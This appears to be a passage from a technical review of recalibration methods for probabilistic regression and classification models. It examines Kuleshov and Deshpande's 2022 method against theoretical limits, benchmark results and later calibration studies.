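Kuleshov and Deshpande admit that the assumption may not provably hold for neural networks, the recalibrators they use. Training a network is a non-convex problem, so gradient descent may reach a poor solution. They respond that networks estimate densities well in practice and that we can check this on held-out data.

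Held-out data give good estimates of the losses of R and H, and therefore of the regret. They can't give a similar estimate of δ, because δ measures the distance from B, whose loss is unknown. Suppose recalibration lowers the rain forecaster's loss from 0.18 to 0.175, and B's loss is 0.17. Held-out data can show the improvement but not the 0.005 that remains. Finding another recalibrator with a lower loss would prove that δ is at least as large as the difference, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that δ is small.

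Measuring calibration error directly can underestimate it, as Kumar, Liang and Ma showed in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019). The usual estimate groups similar probabilities into bins and compares the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency. If the forecasts are too high in half of a bin and too low in the other half, the errors cancel. For any choice of bins and any one-to-one continuous model on the unit interval, they constructed a distribution for which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1.

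Binning can also underestimate calibration error in practice, though less dramatically. In "Verified Uncertainty Calibration", Kumar, Liang and Ma recalibrated an ImageNet classifier by Platt scaling, using 20,000 images, and measured the error on another 25,000. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. They propose fitting a smooth curve and then rounding its output to the average value in each of B bins. This needs on the order of 1/ε² + B samples, compared with B/ε² for binning alone. With 100 bins and an error of 0.05, that means 500 samples instead of 40,000, ignoring constant factors.

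The difficulty applies to Kuleshov and Deshpande's network because its outputs are continuous, and it is worse for whole distributions because they require far more binning. Their reliance on proper losses partly addresses this, because we can compare two models' losses without bins, even when we can't isolate the part of the loss due to calibration.

Gupta and colleagues proved that no recalibrator that keeps distinct forecasts distinct, Platt scaling included, can have a calibration error that shrinks to zero for every possible distribution. Suppose that no forecast ever repeats. In one world, it rains with probability 50% whatever the forecast. In another, the exact forecast determines whether it rains, but rainy and dry forecasts alternate so finely that a calibration set of the given size looks the same as in the first. Answering 50% everywhere would be right in both worlds, but because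 these recalibrators keep every forecast distinct, each of their answers in the second world should be 0% or 100%. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the same limit applies to any parametric method with continuous output, which would include a neural network of fixed size.

The theorem is consistent with the 2022 proofs. The second world violates their assumption, because no recalibrator could come close to B with that much data. The theorem rules out a version of the result without that assumption.

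Binning works without assumptions because it merges neighbouring forecasts, so only the average in each bin has to be right. But it needs a great deal of data. With ten equal bins and the most variable outcomes, Gupta and colleagues' bound allows errors of up to 58 percentage points with 500 cases and 11 with 5,000, at 90% confidence.

### Guarantees for a finite sample

In *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (2023), Capone, Hirche and Pleiss object that the 2022 method guarantees calibration only as the amount of data grows without limit, and that it doesn't let the user optimise sharpness directly. On the first point, Kuleshov and Deshpande had claimed to the contrary that their results hold for finite samples, because δ has a definite value at each m, which comes from the recalibrator's error bound.

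A bound on the recalibrator's error does carry over to the full method, but this helps only if the recalibrator has a useful bound, and Kuleshov and Deshpande give none for the neural network they use. Capone and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about the method as people would use it.

Their point about sharpness is weaker. They choose a separate set of parameters for each quantile, pulling the quantiles as close to the predicted mean as possible while keeping the right share of held-out outcomes below them. This optimises sharpness subject only to quantile calibration. In the earlier example of two groups with different errors, that goal favours forecasts that are too wide for one group and too narrow for the other, which a proper loss doesn't reward.

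*Modular Conformal Calibration* (Marx, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), presented at the same conference as Kuleshov and Deshpande's paper, provides a calibration guarantee that their 2022 proofs lack. It holds for finite samples and applies to any regression model, even one that outputs only a single number. The method builds on conformal prediction, which uses ranks. Suppose we have 99 calibration cases and one new case from the same source, and compute for each the quantile level at which its outcome fell. If there are no ties, the new case is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that its level is at or below the 95th smallest of the 99 is exactly 95%. This result doesn't depend on smoothness, a large m or the number of features.

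The firm guarantee is for coverage averaged over all cases, the property that Kuleshov and Deshpande set out to improve on. A user thus has to choose between this weak property and a stronger one that depends on an unverified assumption. The firm guarantee is not enough for a hospital that wants 90% intervals to be right for high-risk patients as well as on average, because the intervals could still miss more than 10% of the time for those patients.

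More recent theory seeks a compromise by changing how error is measured. Gopalan and Hu's survey, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, treats each measure as a set of tests for distinguishing the forecast probabilities from reality. The smooth calibration error allows only tests that change gradually with the forecast. It ignores the finely alternating patterns behind the impossibility result, and we can estimate it from data.

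Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, proved finite-sample bounds of this kind for kernel methods, which predict by weighting training cases by their similarity to the new one. These methods include a penalty of strength λ that discourages complicated curves. The terms that depend on sample size fall as n^(−1/2) when the input is a single number, as in recalibrating a yes-or-no forecast with one well-chosen kernel, and as n^(−1/4) in general. Both rates assume a fixed λ, but the bound also contains a √λ term, so it approaches zero only if λ shrinks too.

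With perfect optimisation and a kernel that never exceeds 1, Fujisawa and Futami's bound for a single input is √λ + 30/√(nλ), plus a smaller term. Even with the best λ, it doesn't fall below 0.1 until n reaches about 144 million. Actual errors are much smaller. In their experiments recalibrating small networks on two image datasets, the smooth calibration error fell steadily as they added calibration cases. Their proofs cover only yes-or-no outcomes, so they don't supply the missing bound for Kuleshov and Deshpande's regression method.

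## The experiments and what followed, 2022 to 2026

Kuleshov and Deshpande tested their recalibrator on eight small UCI regression datasets and three image datasets. It usually lowered the loss, in one case by a factor of seven. But they didn't measure distribution calibration separately in the regression tests, and those results contradict the paper's claim that the method was never worse than competing methods.

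### Regression: 24 comparisons

For each dataset, Kuleshov and Deshpande set aside a quarter of the cases for testing and 15% of the rest, up to 500, for calibration. On the smallest dataset, they had fewer than 30 cases for fitting the recalibrator.

Kuleshov and Deshpande recalibrated three base models. The first was Bayesian linear regression. The second was a neural network with two layers of 128 units, which approximates a Bayesian neural network by randomly switching off half its units, so that repeated runs give a spread of predictions. The third was a deep ensemble, which averages the forecasts of five networks. They measured the check score, averaged over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and the average error of the point prediction. Some of the more informative results are below, with the average error in brackets, and lower is better for both measures.

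| Dataset and base model | Uncorrected | 2018 method | GP-Beta | 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yacht", linear | 2.43 (6.17) | 2.37 (5.96) | 1.27 (1.50) | 0.35 (0.90) |
| "bank", linear | 17.4 (39.5) | 16.6 (39.1) | 15.4 (34.1) | 14.2 (29.3) |
| "cpu", Bayesian network | 35.5 (74.0) | 28.6 (71.0) | 31.8 (68.4) | 31.3 (66.4) |
| "mpg", deep ensemble | 3.55 (7.66) | 5.20 (11.8) | 3.93 (9.57) | 3.53 (9.01) |

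Eight datasets and three base models give 24 comparisons. The 2022 method had a lower check score than the uncorrected model in 20 of them and the same score, after rounding, in the other four. Compared with the better of its two rivals, it scored lower in 17, the same in four and higher in three.

Kuleshov and Deshpande nevertheless write that their method improves on the others "without ever being worse". Two of the three exceptions are differences of 0.01, which could easily be noise. The third is "cpu" with the Bayesian network, where the 2018 method scored 28.6 and the new one 31.3, a gap larger than the two published margins of error combined.

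The point predictions sometimes got worse too. With the deep ensemble on "mpg", the average error rose from 7.66 to 9.01. This is consistent with the regret result, which concerns the loss that the recalibrator minimises. The check score on "mpg" fell slightly, from 3.55 to 3.53.

The published error margins probably understate the uncertainty. For the uncorrected linear model they are 0.00 on every dataset, although its scores would have changed with a new random test set. The repeated runs therefore seem to have used the same split, with the margins reflecting only the randomness of training. The "Yacht" dataset has about 300 cases, of which fewer than 80 are left for testing.

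Some of the base models were also weak. On "mpg", the deep ensemble's average error was about three times that of linear regression (7.66 against 2.45). On "bank", recalibration reduced the Bayesian network's error from 96.0 to 85.0, but linear regression had an error of 39.5 without recalibration. Changing the base model would have reduced the error on that dataset far more than recalibration did.

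### What the check score can and can't show

Kuleshov and Deshpande say their two metrics "precisely capture" good calibration and low regret. The check score captures regret, but it is the sum of calibration error and refinement. So a score of 0.35 could come from a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose outcomes are hard to predict, or from a miscalibrated one whose outcomes are easier to predict.

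A change in the score is more informative, because recalibration can't improve refinement. If the expected check score falls by 2.08, as the "yacht" result suggests, calibration error in the strong sense must have fallen by at least that much. This is evidence for the method, but it doesn't show how much calibration error is left.

On "yacht", the average error and the check score both fell by a factor of about seven, which suggests that the recalibrator mostly corrected the point predictions. The ratio of the average check score to the average error gives a rough test of this. The ratio is exactly 0.5 for a forecaster who puts all the probability on a single value, and about 0.39 for a correct bell curve of constant width. On "yacht" it was 0.39 both before and after recalibration, so the spread of the forecasts matched their errors about as well at the start as at the end.

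This is plausible for a linear model. If the true relationship is curved, a straight line may still rank the cases well but predict too high in some places and too low in others. A recalibrator that learns the typical outcome for each forecast in effect turns the line into a curve. This correction counts as distribution calibration, because outcomes with the same forecast were not centred where the forecast put them. But badly centred forecasts are a different fault from the overconfident intervals that motivate the paper.

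The same measure helps explain the two odd results. For the Bayesian network on "cpu", the 2022 method had better point predictions than the 2018 method but a less useful spread, with a ratio of 0.47 compared with 0.40. For the ensemble on "mpg", the 2022 method had worse point predictions, but its better spread made up for them, and the ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.39. GP-Beta's ratio on "yacht" was 0.85, which means its forecasts scored worse than its point predictions would have with no spread at all.

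### Image classifiers

The classification tests used MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR10 (small photographs), with ten classes each. For each dataset, Kuleshov and Deshpande fine-tuned a ResNet50, a standard image network, as the base model. They compared their method with a multiclass version of Platt scaling.

| | Calibration error: uncorrected | Platt scaling | 2022 method | Accuracy: uncorrected | 2022 method |
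|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.317 | 0.221 | 0.103 | 99.52% | 99.51% |
| SVHN | 0.598 | 0.328 | 0.267 | 95.08% | 95.09% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.585 | 0.223 | 0.109 | 91.79% | 91.63% |

These results are more consistent than those for regression, and they measure calibration directly. The measure is a sum of squared gaps, as in the 2018 paper, so 0.585 doesn't mean that the probabilities were off by 58 percentage points. It also pools cases with different forecasts, so it doesn't test whether the whole list of ten probabilities is right for each forecast.

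On CIFAR10, recalibration causes 16 extra mistakes per 10,000 images. The recalibrator can lower accuracy because it can change which class has the highest probability. Temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one fitted number, can't do this. Kuleshov and Deshpande say their method also outperforms temperature scaling, but their table of results doesn't include that comparison.

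### Why calibration matters outside the benchmarks

Kuleshov and Deshpande give several reasons for wanting calibrated models. A doctor who reads an automated diagnosis has to judge how far to trust it. In robotics, estimating the probability of a crash is "a key step" towards preventing it. A system that plans ahead with a learned model makes better plans if the model's probabilities are right. A system that learns by trial and error uses its uncertainty to decide what to try next, and may waste trials on useless actions if its intervals are wrong.

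This case for safety is about reliable prediction. A calibrated crash probability helps only if a person or control system acts on it. The paper's experiments test only prediction, not medical, robotic or planning tasks. For evidence that calibration improves decisions, Kuleshov and Deshpande cite earlier work on planning, bandits (repeated choices between options with unknown rewards) and Bayesian optimisation.

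The examples do show why average calibration may not be enough. Jung, Kelen and Benczúr (2026), in *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration*, describe a self-driving car that passes a test of quantile calibration because its overconfidence in fog offsets its underconfidence in clear weather. A test of distribution calibration could expose the problem, but only if the car's forecasts differ between the two conditions.

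Deshpande and Kuleshov have since taken calibration into several of these areas. ML Anthology's *Deshpande, Shachi*, a publication list, includes three later papers on the subject:

- *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (2024), with Charles Marx, concerns the search for the best settings of a system when each trial is expensive. A model forecasts the result of each possible trial, and its uncertainty determines which one to run next.
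- *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) concerns studies in which people were not assigned to a treatment at random. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment.
- *Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret* (2025), again with Marx, takes the two aims of the 2022 paper, calibration and low regret, to data that an opponent may choose.

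The first and third address a limitation of the 2022 method, which assumes that calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from the same source. This assumption fails in Bayesian optimisation, where each trial depends on the results of earlier ones, and against an adversary, who can change the pattern as soon as the recalibrator has learned it.

Small calibration errors in propensity scores can badly distort the estimated effect of a treatment. Researchers often weight each treated person by one divided by the score, so that people who were unlikely to get the treatment stand in for similar people who didn't get it. Someone with a score of 1% counts as 100 people. If the true probability is 5%, that person should count as only 20, and a few such errors can dominate the estimate.

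### Larger comparisons

Eight small datasets are a narrow basis for general advice. In *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) used 57 datasets, each with 135 to 50,000 cases. They trained three kinds of neural network on 65% of each dataset, held out 15% for calibration, and averaged the results over five random splits. They compared post-hoc methods, which correct a trained model, with methods that penalise miscalibration during training.

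The post-hoc methods gave significantly better quantile calibration with every kind of base model. Dheur and Ben Taieb attribute this to the finite-sample guarantee of conformal prediction, and they prove that the 2018 method, with a tiny change to how it counts cases, is a form of conformal prediction. The penalties did better on the continuous ranked probability score for two of the three kinds of network. This is partly because Dheur and Ben Taieb chose the strength of each penalty so that this score would worsen by at most 10% on validation data. Combining a penalty with a post-hoc correction did not significantly improve calibration, and it made the losses worse.

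It is less clear how often the uncorrected networks were miscalibrated. Dheur and Ben Taieb report p-values of zero for most of the 57 datasets, but also say their test rejected calibration on only 11. These can't both be right, because a p-value of zero leads to rejection at any threshold.

The study supports Kuleshov and Deshpande's choice to correct a finished model, but it doesn't test their method. The only kind of calibration it measures is quantile calibration. Dheur and Ben Taieb cite the 2019 and 2022 methods as reasons to consider distribution calibration promising for later work.

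Dheur and Ben Taieb's next paper, *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (2024), built quantile recalibration into training. At each step, the algorithm computes the quantile levels of the outcomes in a batch of 512 cases, fits a smooth curve to them and uses it to correct the forecasts. It then updates the network to reduce the log loss of the corrected forecasts. After training, a final correction on held-out data restores the conformal guarantee.

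Dheur and Ben Taieb's method is close to the "calibrated risk minimization" of Kuleshov and Deshpande's preprint, which called for the lowest possible loss among calibrated models. Dheur and Ben Taieb used the weaker kind of calibration, however. They trained 81,926 models on the same 57 datasets. On most datasets, their method had a lower log loss than ordinary post-hoc recalibration, with similar calibration, but each training step took nearly twice as long as without recalibration. When they applied the recalibration curve during training without letting the network adapt to it, the log loss was significantly worse.

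However, they found no significant difference in the continuous ranked probability score. That score is equivalent to an averaged check score, so the advantage might not have appeared in a comparison like the one in the 2022 paper. They again left distribution calibration to future work.

### A direct test of distribution calibration

Jung and colleagues tested for distribution calibration, which the 2022 regression experiments did not measure. They used a test that David Widmann and colleagues published in 2021. It pairs each forecast with the actual outcome, then pairs the same forecast with an outcome drawn at random from the forecast itself. If the model is distribution calibrated, the two collections of pairs have the same distribution. The test measures the distance between them and rejects calibration if the distance is too large to be chance.

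They applied the test to 11 datasets and four kinds of base model, with 20 random splits of each dataset. Except on the smallest datasets, the test generally rejected distribution calibration for the uncorrected models, the 2018 method and GP-Beta. The 2018 method was still the best at quantile calibration, the property it was designed for. GP-Beta's poor results are more surprising, because it aims for distribution calibration. The setup may have hurt its results, since its code accepts only bell-shaped forecasts and the team had to replace more complicated ones with bell curves of the same mean and variance.

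Jung and colleagues' own method passed more often. It has the same target as the 2022 recalibrator but estimates it without a neural network. The corrected forecast is a weighted collection of outcomes from the calibration set, generally with more weight on cases whose forecasts resemble the one being corrected. It therefore gives no probability to outcomes more extreme than any in the calibration set, which would be a drawback for estimating the risk of rare disasters.

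The new method usually improved the continuous ranked probability score only slightly. Adding the calibration cases to the base model's training data improved the score about as much, but left the model significantly miscalibrated. This result confirms that a model can achieve a better overall score, such as those in the 2022 regression table, and still be substantially miscalibrated.

The comparison omits Kuleshov and Deshpande's 2022 quantile network. Jung and colleagues describe earlier recalibration methods as either targeting a weak form of calibration or making restrictive assumptions about the shape of the error. The quantile network does neither, so it would have been the most informative method to compare against. Passing on the smaller test sets is also weak evidence of calibration. "Yacht", for example, leaves only 31 test cases, too few to detect much miscalibration.

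### Doubts about the loss, and more informative inputs

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, question fitting recalibrators with a proper loss, which is central to the 2022 method. They argue that a flexible recalibrator can overfit a finite calibration set. The set records which class occurred in each case but not how likely that class was, so the recalibrator can lower its loss by pushing the probability of each observed class towards 100%. They propose a different objective for classifiers, with an explicit bound on the calibration error.

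The overfitting objection is strongest for large recalibrators and small calibration sets. Kuleshov and Deshpande's classification recalibrator was small, and its calibration error on test images was less than half that of Platt scaling on two of the three datasets, so overfitting can't have been severe there. Overfitting is a greater risk in the regression experiments with a few dozen calibration cases.

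Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, still use a proper loss to train and select their classifiers. During training, their method encourages a network to make similar predictions for cases with similar internal representations. It lowered the log loss in all 11 of their main settings compared with ordinary training.

They then applied five post-hoc calibrators to every trained model, but not Kuleshov and Deshpande's 2022 recalibrator. Two of the five, including temperature scaling, work on the classifier's outputs, as the 2022 recalibrator does. The other three also use the network's internal representation of each case. These three can correct two identical forecasts differently, but they have to learn from many more input values per case.
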